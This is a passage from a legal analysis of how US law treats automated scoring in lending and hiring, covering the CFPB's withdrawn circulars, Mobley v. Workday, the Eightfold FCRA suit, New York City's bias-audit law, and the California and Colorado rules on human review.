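Some lenders use separate software to estimate how much each input contributed to a complex model's result. The CFPB warned that these explanations only approximate the model, and that lenders must be able to check their accuracy. A lender could partly check them by improving the listed factors in an applicant's file and running the model again. If the score barely changes, the listed reasons are probably wrong.

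Under the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), lenders could not simply tick the nearest reason on the checklist of common reasons in the regulator's sample forms if it did not accurately and specifically describe why they had refused credit. In an example summarised by the law firm BH Law PLLC, an AI model refuses someone because of their profession. Giving the reason as "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough, even if the model had learned to associate the profession with low future earnings.

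The CFPB withdrew both circulars as official guidance on 12 May 2025, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025) that covered 67 documents. It said it would issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden of compliance, and that it was cutting enforcement back to what statutes required. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

The circulars mainly interpreted rules that remain in force, so their withdrawal changed the law less than it may appear. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, as it stood in August 2026, still requires reasons that accurately describe the factors a lender considered or scored, with no exception for complex models. If a model scored someone's profession, a refusal letter citing projected income instead would seem to break this rule with or without the 2023 circular.

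Enforcement may have changed more. The CFPB said it did not intend to prioritise action against companies that departed from guidance it had withdrawn. Applicants can still sue under the ECOA, and the National Consumer Law Center, a consumer group, has advised lawyers on using the withdrawn documents in court (NCLC (2025)). Judges do not have to follow these documents, but may find their interpretation of Regulation B persuasive.

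### Models that discriminate without intent

The CFPB changed Regulation B in April 2026. The summary of the changes in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* lists three, none of which removes the duty to give reasons. The most important for scoring models was the removal of the "effects test", which could make a lender liable for a policy that disadvantaged a protected group without sufficient justification, even if the lender had not meant to discriminate. The other two narrowed the rule against discouraging applications and restricted lending programmes for disadvantaged groups.

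Suppose a model gives fewer points to people who have recently moved, and members of one ethnic group move more often than other people. Until July 2026, the CFPB's commentary on scoring systems said that someone could challenge a neutral factor like this under the effects test, but *Comment for 1002.2* no longer includes that sentence. Intentional discrimination remains unlawful, but it is especially hard to prove when a model derived the factor from past lending data and nobody at the lender chose it.

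A notice is a poor substitute for the effects test. An applicant might learn from it that "time at current address" counted against them, but not that the same factor excluded far more people from one group than from another, and they do not have the data to find that pattern themselves.

The commentary still says that scoring systems generally treat applicants objectively, and that unequal treatment could occur when a lender combines a score with individual discretion. It therefore sees the lender's discretion as the risk, while European law mostly treats human involvement as a safeguard against automated errors. The studies of reviewers in Allegheny County and in the European Commission's experiment suggest that both views are partly right.

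The new rule took effect on 21 July 2026. Housing groups and two companies had sued in Washington in May, arguing that the ECOA itself allows claims based on effects, but they did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds. Written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), which expects the dispute to reach the Supreme Court. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed a second lawsuit on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Another federal regulator, the Federal Trade Commission, has also stopped enforcing claims based on effects (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

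### No right to a second look

The main advantage of the US approach is that a lender cannot avoid the notice required by the ECOA by employing an officer only to confirm automated refusals.

Neither the ECOA nor the FCRA gives a refused applicant a general right to have a person reconsider the application. Suppose the applicant started a better-paid job last week, and the model counted the short employment against them. The notice would show that length of employment mattered. The applicant could write to the lender or apply again, but the lender could put the new application through the same model. The FCRA's right to dispute errors would not help, because the employment record is correct. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, if it applied and the lender relied on the contract exception, the applicant could insist that a person hear the explanation.

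The notice also depends on the lender having refused something. If an applicant asks for $8,000 and accepts the lender's offer of $5,000 at a higher interest rate, there is no adverse action under Regulation B. The lender then owes no statement of specific reasons, even if a mistake in its model caused the worse offer. The FCRA partly fills this gap by generally requiring a lender to send a notice when it uses a credit report to set terms materially worse than those a substantial proportion of its customers get. This notice prompts the person to check the report for errors, but it would not reveal an error in the lender's own model.

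Regulation B also excludes most refusals at the point of sale. If a fraud model wrongly flags a shopper's spending as suspicious and the card issuer blocks the purchase, the shopper usually has no right to an explanation under the ECOA. A model can also overestimate someone's ability to repay and approve a loan they cannot afford. Regulation B does not require the lender to give reasons for an approval, and the lender can give notice of it by paying out the money.

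## When is a hiring tool's output an employment decision in the US?

Unlike a lender that refuses a loan, an American employer generally does not have to tell a rejected job applicant why. Applicants who think software unfairly ruled them out rely mainly on discrimination law. That law covers rankings and filters as well as final choices, but applicants must usually show that the tool put a protected group at a disadvantage. Some cities and states have added rules for hiring tools, and those rules differ in how much a tool must contribute to a decision to be covered.

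### Filters and final choices

Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against discrimination at work, employers may not refuse to hire applicants because of race, sex or another protected trait, or "limit, segregate, or classify" them in ways that tend to deprive them of opportunities because of such a trait. Ranking applicants is one way of classifying them. In 1978, federal agencies adopted guidelines that defined a selection procedure as any measure or procedure "used as a basis for any employment decision".

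Title VII's disparate impact rule, like the effects test that the CFPB removed from its credit rules, applies even when an employer did not intend to discriminate. A practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group is unlawful unless the employer shows that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business.

The Supreme Court applied the rule to a preliminary screen in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). State employees had to pass a written test before managers would consider them for promotion to supervisor. About 54% of Black candidates passed, compared with 80% of white candidates. The state then promoted 23% of all the Black candidates and 14% of all the white ones, and offered this overall result as a defence. The Court rejected it because the people who failed the test had already lost their chance at promotion. By the same reasoning, an employer whose software excludes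 too many Black applicants cannot defend it by showing that recruiters chose fairly among those who remained.

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing the disparate impact rule. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, to stop using the rule in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The EEOC has also deleted its guidance on AI in hiring. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* that the Justice Department argued in a June 2026 memo that the EEOC's disparate impact guidelines conflict with Title VII, and that 14 state attorneys general replied in September that the rule remains lawful. Applicants can still sue under the rule because Congress wrote it into Title VII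 in 1991.

### The claim against Workday

The most important test of these laws is *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in federal court in California. Workday supplies software that employers use to collect, process and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and got none. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, claiming that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

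Mobley first had to show that discrimination law applied to a software supplier. Title VII and the federal laws on age and disability discrimination bind employers, their agents and employment agencies. In January 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint because Mobley had not shown that Workday was an employment agency, as Law and the Workplace's *Job Applicant's Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss* (2024) explains. Mobley then also argued that Workday was the employers' agent.

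That argument succeeded in July 2024. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Lin, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, held that an agent may be liable when an employer delegates to it a function that employers traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants. According to Mobley, Workday's software was "participating in the decision-making process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, not just applying the employers' criteria. Lin saw no basis in the statutes for treating software differently from a person who did the same work.

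Lin also thought that Workday's position would leave a gap in liability. She asked its lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that deliberately screened out graduates of historically Black colleges without telling the employers. The lawyer agreed that employers would be liable for intentional discrimination only if they knew about the screening, so if the vendor was not liable either, nobody would be. The EU Court of Justice relied on a similar concern in the SCHUFA case.

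Lin allowed Mobley's federal disparate impact claims to proceed. She rejected the employment agency theory for good, because Mobley had found the vacancies without Workday's help. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them.

### Whose criteria does the software apply?

Lin contrasted Workday's tools with two simpler ones, a spreadsheet and an email service. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent. An email provider whose service delivers the rejections is not an agent either. In both cases the employer has chosen whom to reject, and the software only helps carry out that choice.

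This distinction differs from the one Article 22 of the GDPR makes between automated and human decisions. If a hospital sets its system to reject every applicant without a nursing licence, the rejection may involve no human, but the vendor has probably not acted as the hospital's agent because the hospital chose the rule. If the vendor's model instead rates a licensed nurse as a poor match and a recruiter then rejects her, the vendor may be liable even though a person made the final choice.

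It also affects how much the timing of a rejection can prove. Mobley applied for a job at Unum at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. Lin accepted that night-time emails like this one made it plausible that software was rejecting him. But a quick rejection could also come from a rule the employer had set, in which case Workday would be closer to the spreadsheet's maker. The court did not have to decide at this stage which explanation was right.

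### What it means to be denied a recommendation

On 16 May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed Mobley's age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other people can choose to join. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and "were denied employment recommendations". Workday objected that the group had no members, saying that it did not recommend applicants, screen them out or predict their success.

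Lin found this hard to reconcile with Workday's description of its products, including its website's advertisement of "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations". Workday's Candidate Skills Match feature extracts skills from the job posting and the application, compares them and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", unless it cannot give a score. Lin thought that a "low" rating could count as denying someone a recommendation, even if Workday's software could not reject anyone without the employer's participation.

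Under her definition, an applicant has been denied a recommendation if:

- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application
- the result was not a recommendation to hire
- Workday passed the result to the employer or automatically rejected the applicant.

This left unclear how to treat ratings in the middle of the scale. If 200 applicants are rated "strong" and the employer interviews ten people, a "good" rating is probably as useless as a "low" one, even though it may sound like a recommendation. Lin told the parties to try to agree on where to draw the line.

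In Lin's view, the group shared a central question, which was whether Workday's system disadvantaged applicants over 40, so Mobley did not have to show that every employer gave the ratings the same weight. The injury was having to compete on unequal terms, so an applicant could seek an order to stop the practice without proving that they would otherwise have got the job. Damages might require more individual proof.

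Under this reasoning, a recommendation can be harmful in itself. The SCHUFA test depends on whether a score determines the result in practice, whereas a discriminatory ranking could disadvantage an applicant even if recruiters often departed from it. But the order only allowed the plaintiffs to notify other applicants, and Workday could later ask the court to break up the group. In July 2025 Lin confirmed that the group included applicants whom employers had assessed with features from HiredScore, which Workday had bought the year before.

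### The rulings of 2026

The age claim faced a further obstacle because the ban on classifying people in harmful ways in the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 mentions only employees, while Title VII's matching ban also mentions applicants. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that applicants therefore cannot bring disparate impact claims under the Act. According to HR Dive, Workday argued that Congress had tried and failed to amend the Act to cover applicants. In March 2026 Lin rejected this argument and let the age claims continue, but dismissed some claims under California law and one plaintiff's disability claim, while allowing the plaintiffs to correct them.

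Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, thought commentators had exaggerated the March order and that little had changed. That seems right for the case as it stood, since Lin had already accepted in 2024 that applicants could bring such claims. That issue could still decide the age claim on appeal. Workday asked to appeal it immediately, but Lin refused in July, saying a mid-case appeal would not advance the case (Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

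In June, Lin had allowed the corrected claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. The plaintiffs, now four people, said that Workday designed its tools and ran the screening from its California headquarters. Lin held that this was enough of a connection to the state, even for applicants who lived elsewhere. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* also reports that she rejected Workday's argument that its liability should depend on that of its customers. Under a 2023 ruling by California's Supreme Court, an agent is directly liable for its own part in activities that the Act regulates.

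The June ruling also let one plaintiff argue that hiring software could infer poor health from signs such as gaps for medical leave. Lin dismissed another plaintiff's new claim of discrimination against Asian Americans, and struck out the argument that Workday's use of the same procedures to choose its own staff made it liable as a direct employer. The plaintiffs had added both without the court's permission, so she did not reject either on its merits.

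### Workday's defence

Workday has consistently argued that its customers decide whom to hire. In November 2026 it told the court it was "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises two filings. In one, Workday opposes the plaintiffs' request to represent nationwide classes of applicants on claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination. In the other, it asks Judge Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. She is due to hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

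Workday says that each customer chooses which AI features to turn on and how to configure them, and that recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject. On this view, a court would have to decide job by job whether an employer had delegated anything to Workday. The plaintiffs challenge three features: Candidate Skills Match, one that measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and one that finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says two different companies built these features and trained them on different data, which makes it harder to treat them as a single system.

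Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the age collective. This is a more serious objection than the claim that customers decide, because someone whose application never went through the AI features has no case even under Lin's broad definition. Workday's software can show which customers enabled a feature, and in 2025 Workday confirmed that it could identify a particular applicant's Candidate Skills Match score if the customer consented, so records could settle whether the AI scored many of these applicants.

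The plaintiffs' declarations describe applications to 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and to nearly 500 that had not. Workday points out that the applicants report rejection or silence from both groups. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most applications fail at any employer. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants of similar ability reach an interview, with and without the features. The plaintiffs' expert has not done this for age, because the data the parties exchanged did not include applicants' ages. The expert also declined to give an opinion on causation. Lin had suggested in 2025 that graduation years could stand in for age. Without some such estimate, the plaintiffs may be unable to prove their claim even if Workday's tools took part in the decisions.

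### Applicant scores as consumer reports

A second lawsuit does not require proof of discrimination. In January 2026 Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, whose software scores applicants from 0 to 5 on how likely they are to succeed in a job. Their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, written by Outten & Golden and Towards Justice, claims that these scores are consumer reports and that Eightfold is legally a consumer reporting agency, like a company that sells credit reports or background checks.

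Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a consumer report includes information from a reporting agency about someone's credit, character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life, if anyone uses or expects to use it "in whole or in part" as a factor in deciding eligibility for employment. A score can therefore fall under the Act without determining the result. Expected use can also be enough to bring a report under the Act, which avoids the timing problem in the SCHUFA judgment.

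If the plaintiffs are right, applicants would gain rights before a rejection as well as after it. An employer must get an applicant's permission before obtaining a consumer report, and must give them a copy before rejecting them based on it. The applicant could then point out, for example, that Eightfold had attributed someone else's job history to them. The National Law Review notes that the plaintiffs do not have to prove bias, and that the Act provides damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, which could add up to a large sum in a class action.

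The dispute is mainly about whether Eightfold is a reporting agency. The plaintiffs say that it combines applications with data from social media, career sites and its own database of more than a billion people's profiles, and that employers often discard low-ranked applicants before anyone reads their applications. Eightfold denies the allegations and says that its platform uses data that candidates intentionally shared or customers provided. In April 2026, it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it makes software that employers build into their own systems for internal use (MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026)). By then, the case had moved from a California state court to the federal court that is hearing *Mobley* (Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026)).

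The outcome may depend on where the data came from. If Eightfold only compared an applicant's CV with the employer's job description, it would resemble a tool the employer used to read its own files. It would look more like an agency compiling a report if it added information that neither the applicant nor the employer had supplied. In 2024, the CFPB similarly suggested that a company that scores workers could be covered if it used data from other employers or public sources, but it withdrew that guidance in May 2025.

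TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues against extending the Act to this kind of software. Mills treated the question as still open in October 2026. Workday and Eightfold both present themselves as suppliers of tools, but the plaintiffs must prove different things. Mobley must show that Workday performed part of the employer's job of selecting people, whereas Kistler and Bhaumik must show that Eightfold gathered or evaluated information about them and supplied the result to someone else.

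### New York City's test of weight

New York City was the first large US jurisdiction to require bias audits of hiring software. Its Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

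The audit compares how often the tool favours different groups. If it selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the impact ratio for women is 21 divided by 30, or 0.7. Federal agencies have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 prohibits an employer from using such a tool only if the tool has not been audited or the employer has not given the required notices. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, so it would not have tested Mobley's claims about age and disability.

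All these duties depend on the tool's role. The law applies to software that produces a score, classification or recommendation which an employer uses to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions about hiring or promotion. Read naturally, "substantially assist" could include a score that recruiters take seriously but often overrule. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection adopted a much narrower definition in April 2023. Under its rule, a tool is covered only if the employer:

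1. relies solely on the output, with no other factors
2. gives the output more weight than any other single criterion
3. uses the output to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgment.

The second condition produces odd results. Suppose three employers use the same tool and calculate each applicant's total in different ways:

| Employer | Weight of the tool's score | Weight of other criteria | Covered by the second condition? |
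|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | Recruiter's review 30%, work sample 30% | Yes |
| B | 33% | Recruiter's review 33%, work sample 34% | No |
| C | 45% | Recruiter's review and work sample, marked together, 55% | No |

Employer C gives the score more weight than employer A does, but avoids the condition by combining the other two criteria into one. The stated weights may also be a poor measure of the score's real influence. If recruiters give nearly everyone seven out of ten, their marks hardly separate the applicants, and a score with a small official weight can decide how applicants are ranked.

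Most employers do not use written weights. A recruiter may glance at a score, read a CV and form an impression, and the employer then has to judge whether the score counted for more than any other factor. If the employer decides it did not, it does not have to commission an audit, publish anything or tell the city why. The employer's own view of the tool's importance therefore determines, at least initially, whether the law applies.

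Using a tool as a filter should be a clearer case. If 1,000 people apply and recruiters open only the 100 highest-ranked applications, the score is the only factor considered for the other 900. But the employer might reply that recruiters were free to open any application and considered the whole list. To disprove this, the city would need records of which applications recruiters opened.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

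Early results suggest that few employers thought the law applied to them, or that few complied. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

The study's title refers to how hard that figure is to interpret. An employer without a published audit might not use hiring software, might use it in a way that falls below the threshold, or might be breaking the law. An outsider looking at its website cannot tell which. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. This could mean that the tools were fair, but employers with worse results also had a reason not to publish, and instead to change how they used a tool or conclude that it was not covered.

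In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller found the city's enforcement ineffective. The city had checked 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. City helpline staff misdirected most of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools. The city also relied mainly on complaints, which was unlikely to work well because applicants who receive no notice may not know that a tool was used.

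According to Mills, the city has investigated employers proactively since January 2026 and has issued its first substantial fines, which can reach $1,500 per violation per day. More inspections should find employers that plainly rely on a tool and have ignored the law. They will be less useful for employers that use a score as one factor among several, because an inspector must still work out how much the score counted.

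### California and Illinois

California sets a much lower threshold. Its civil rights regulations on employment, in force since October 2025, define an automated-decision system as a computational process that makes a decision "or facilitates human decision making" about an employment benefit, such as a job or a promotion. A tool that ranks CVs is covered even if a recruiter reads all of them and gives the ranking little weight. The regulations generally exclude ordinary software such as spreadsheets and word processors.

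These regulations apply even if an employer decides that the tool was only a minor consideration. But they demand less of employers than New York's law, since they do not require an audit or a notice to applicants, though a court may consider whether an employer tested its system for bias. They mainly apply California's existing ban on discrimination to these systems and require employers to keep the data for four years. They also define an employer's agent to include someone who screens applicants on the employer's behalf through an automated system, which closely matches the theory in *Mobley*. California's separate privacy regulations impose further duties under a different definition.

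A low threshold is easier to justify when the law prohibits discrimination than when it requires an annual audit of every covered tool. Under a ban on discrimination, an employer whose tool treats people fairly loses little by being covered, apart from the cost of keeping records. The greater burden of annual audits helps explain why New York's regulator looked for a narrower threshold, but it does not justify leaving the assessment to employers.

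Illinois law also covers AI tools that influence employment decisions without making them. Under an amendment to the state's Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, employers may not use AI in recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal if it has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. They also may not use ZIP codes as a substitute for a protected characteristic. The amendment defines AI to include systems that generate recommendations or predictions as well as decisions. Unlike New York's law, it does not require the tool to outweigh other factors.

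Consider an employer whose recruiter reads every application and treats a model's score as a quarter of the total, less than the weight of the interview. Its legal position would differ from place to place:

| Law | Does the score's modest weight take it outside the law? | Main duty if the law applies |
|---|---|---|
| Federal discrimination law | No | Justify the score if it disproportionately excludes a protected group |
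| New York City's Local Law 144 | Yes, unless the score overrules other conclusions | Obtain an annual audit, publish a summary and notify candidates |
| California's civil rights regulations | No | Avoid unlawful discrimination and keep records for four years |
| Illinois's Human Rights Act | No | Avoid discriminatory effects and give notice of the use of AI |

The Illinois notice could help people who would otherwise never learn that an employer had used a model. But the amendment requires notice to "an employee", even though the uses it lists include recruitment and hiring. An employer might therefore argue that it doesn't have to notify outside applicants, who need the notice most. The state's Department of Human Rights took a broader view in draft rules, under which employers should tell applicants when AI influences or facilitates a hiring decision.

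## What counts as automated decision-making in California and Colorado?

The New York City and Illinois laws on automated tools cover only employment. From 1 January 2027, rules in California and Colorado will also cover lending, housing, education and health care. California's privacy regulations apply when software takes a person's place in a decision, while Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 also covers software that influences a person's decision. Both states call the software automated decision-making technology (ADMT), but a system can be covered in one state and not the other.

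### California's three conditions

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) finalised its regulations in September 2025 under the state's general privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act. They define ADMT as technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace human decision-making or "substantially replace" it. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), a business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses a system's output to make a decision without human involvement. A reviewer's work counts as human involvement only if the reviewer:

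- knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information
- has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

If a reviewer meets all three conditions, the business has none of the duties that apply to ADMT. The conditions closely resemble the European criteria of competence, relevant data and authority. A loan officer who has training and full authority but never opens the file would fail the second condition.

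An earlier CPPA draft also covered technology that would "execute a decision" or "substantially facilitate" human decision-making. The first phrase could have covered software that merely carries out a person's choice, such as a program that sends refusal letters. The second could have covered a score that strongly guided an attentive officer. The agency narrowed the definition in May 2025 after broad criticism. Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom had also urged the agency to be cautious. The law firm Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* notes that the final version is closer to the GDPR's focus on fully automated decisions.

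Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that a business using a system that remains covered must give notice no later than when it collects the data. The notice must describe what affects the output, what part a human plays and how the business would decide if the person opted out. People can also ask how the system processed their data and what output it produced. The business must either let them opt out or offer an appeal to someone who can overturn the decision. An employer need not offer either if it uses the system only to assess applicants' ability to do the job and the system does not unlawfully discriminate.

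California's regulations apply only to businesses that meet a size threshold, such as annual revenue of about $28 million or data on 100,000 consumers or households. Colorado's law has no size threshold and also covers non-profit organisations.

### Colorado's two-part test

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's law on 14 May 2026. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines ADMT to include technology whose output people use to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. That describes almost any score or ranking, but the main duties apply only when the technology "materially influences" a consequential decision. This test has two parts:

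1. The output is a "non-de minimis" factor in the decision, meaning that its role is more than negligible.
2. The output affects the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying" or otherwise meaningfully altering how someone makes the decision.

Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count.

The second part can be read in two ways. A causal reading gives more weight to the word "outcome", so a score affects the outcome only if the result might have been different without it. But the list of examples suggests a broader reading, which gives more weight to the phrase about how someone makes the decision. On that reading, a recommendation can be enough if it changes how the officer decides, even if the officer would have refused the loan anyway. The difference matters most for careful officers, who often agree with a score for reasons of their own.

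### Actions, summaries and chatbots

Colorado defines a consequential decision as a "decision, determination, or action" that relates to someone's pay or to their access to, eligibility for, or selection for certain opportunities or services. These include insurance and essential government services, which California's rules do not cover. Worse prices or terms also count if they are likely to materially limit access. Federal Regulation B does not entitle someone who accepts a smaller loan on worse terms to reasons, but Colorado's law might entitle them to an explanation.

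Because of the word "action," closing an account can count as a consequential decision even if nobody can identify a separate decision to close it. This could matter for AI agents. The law excludes routine processes that do not materially influence access or eligibility, including the communication of decisions. In the loan example, sending the letter is therefore excluded, though the refusal still counts.

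The law also excludes tools that people use solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. The exclusion makes sense for a program that puts bank statements in date order. It is riskier for one that condenses a ten-page application to half a page, and the same is true of the medical summaries that the European Commission's draft exempts. Because of the word "solely", a tool that also labels the applicant "high risk" would not qualify for the exclusion.

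A separate exclusion covers chat tools that give people information, recommendations or other content. It applies only if nobody markets, configures or intends the tool for use in a consequential decision, and the tool's terms of use prohibit such use. A developer could meet the second condition by adding a sentence to its terms. If a landlord ignores those terms and asks the tool which of two tenants to reject, the landlord intends to use it in a consequential decision, so the exclusion arguably no longer applies to that use. The developer could still avoid its own duties under the law, because those depend on how it marketed, sold or configured the tool.

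### Notices and human review

Before using a covered system, the deployer must notify the people affected. A prominent public notice near the point where they apply is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. It must also explain the person's rights and how to request more information, including who developed the system and where the data came from.

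The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft published in August, would require deployers to disclose more detail, including any score that was a principal reason for the result and the data behind that score. A deployer that could not accurately explain the principal reasons would be in breach. The CFPB took a similar position on complex credit models in guidance it withdrew in 2025.

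Under the August draft, a lender could use its federal refusal notice instead of sending a second letter if it added the instructions for getting more information and the explanation of the applicant's Colorado rights.

One of those rights is to correct inaccurate data, though not scores or predictions. Another is to have a person reconsider the decision, which federal credit law does not provide. An applicant whose better-paid job began after the model scored them could put that to a human reviewer. The reviewer must:

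- have authority to approve, change or override the decision
- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available
- have training in how to conduct the review
- not "default to the system output"
- have enough information to understand the output's purpose, limitations, types of input and main factors.

The fourth requirement addresses a weakness in most definitions of human review: a qualified reviewer may simply agree with the computer. It is the hardest requirement to check, since a low override rate proves little on its own. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce (2026) argues that the law requires only a trained reviewer with the authority to override the decision, and criticises the attorney general's more detailed rule on reviews on that basis. This reading leaves out three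 of the law's own requirements, including the one about defaulting to the output.

Deployers must offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which is the larger limitation. A lender that refuses thousands of small loans might argue that reviews would cost more than the loans earn. Applicants cannot sue under the new law, because only the attorney general can enforce it. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to Levi and Ghaemmaghami in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*. Until 2030, the attorney general must generally give a company 60 days to correct a fixable violation, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

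### What Colorado replaced

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which never took effect, would have covered AI systems that were a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision. This test was fairly easy to meet, because an output only had to assist in making the decision and be capable of altering the outcome. Under the state's 2026 law, the output must actually affect the outcome, but the law is not limited to AI.

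The bigger change was to companies' duties. The 2024 Act would have required them to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, carry out annual impact assessments and maintain a risk management programme. Levi and Ghaemmaghami describe sustained opposition from industry, which considered these duties unworkable and especially burdensome for small companies. The new law replaces them with requirements for notices, corrections and reviews. Existing state discrimination law still applies, and courts can divide fault between a system's developer and its deployer.

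In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the 2024 Act. The Justice Department moved to join the case, arguing that the Act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional differences between groups. On 27 April a magistrate judge protected companies from penalties for violations that occur up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Colorado replaced the Act less than three weeks later.

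Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the case was continuing in October and enforcement was suspended. But the April order concerned the 2024 Act, and there is little sign that it would delay the new law. The Justice Department's argument would also be harder to make against the new law, which contains no duty to prevent unintentional discrimination.

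### The attorney general's two standards

The law lets the attorney general clarify what "materially influence" means. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) asked for comments on two standards. Under Standard 1, an output would be negligible only if its impact was trifling, trivial or incidental. It would not be negligible merely because other factors mattered more. Under Standard 2, an output could be negligible if other, independent factors played a "significantly larger role". According to Crenshaw, the attorney general's interim draft of 6 October adopted Standard 2.

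Both versions presume material influence when three things are true: the output concerns the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it or it filtered what they saw, and the result is consistent with it. Under Standard 2 as proposed in August, the deployer could rebut the presumption with evidence that:

- the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information
- the result was consistent with that information
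- the decision-maker had the authority and the expertise to decide on that basis.

These conditions look much like California's test for human involvement. Standard 2 therefore restores much of that test as a defence, although the Colorado legislature had left it out of the definition of material influence.

Crenshaw reports that the October draft also accepts "consistently applied hard cut-offs" as evidence against material influence. The August version of Standard 1 had a similar provision for documented factors other than the output, such as a minimum grade for admission to a school. A lender's minimum income requirement could count in the same way. A cut-off applied to the model's own score should not count, because that would exempt the lenders that rely on scores most heavily.

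At a hearing on 26 October, business groups asked for more time and changes to the rules, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules. The attorney general has until 1 January to adopt the final version, and has said enforcement will initially focus on "egregious and intentional violations".

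### A careful officer and a perfunctory one

California's rules will not apply to many real loan refusals because the state's privacy law exempts personal information that lenders handle under the main federal financial privacy law. This exemption covers most of the data in a consumer loan application. Colorado's law applies to some kinds of data that are exempt in California, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026). The loan example can still show how the two tests differ if we assume that the California lender's data is not exempt.

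The perfunctory officer clicks to accept the recommendation without opening the file, so the lender owes the duties in both states. Under California's rules, the lender has substantially replaced human decision-making because the officer did not analyse the output or any other information. Colorado's law applies because the recommendation was the main factor in the refusal and settled the outcome.

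The careful officer reads the applicant's bank statements and payslips, knows what the model leaves out, and can approve the loan. This officer also refuses. In California, the officer meets all three conditions, so the refusal is outside the rules however much weight the officer gave the score. In Colorado, the weight matters:

| How the officer refuses | California | Colorado, under Standard 2 |
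|---|---|---|
| Clicks without opening the file | Covered | Covered |
| Studies the file, but gives the score as much weight as everything else together | Not covered | Probably covered |
| Studies the file and refuses mainly because rent and debts take up most of the applicant's income | Not covered | Presumed covered, but the lender can probably rebut this |

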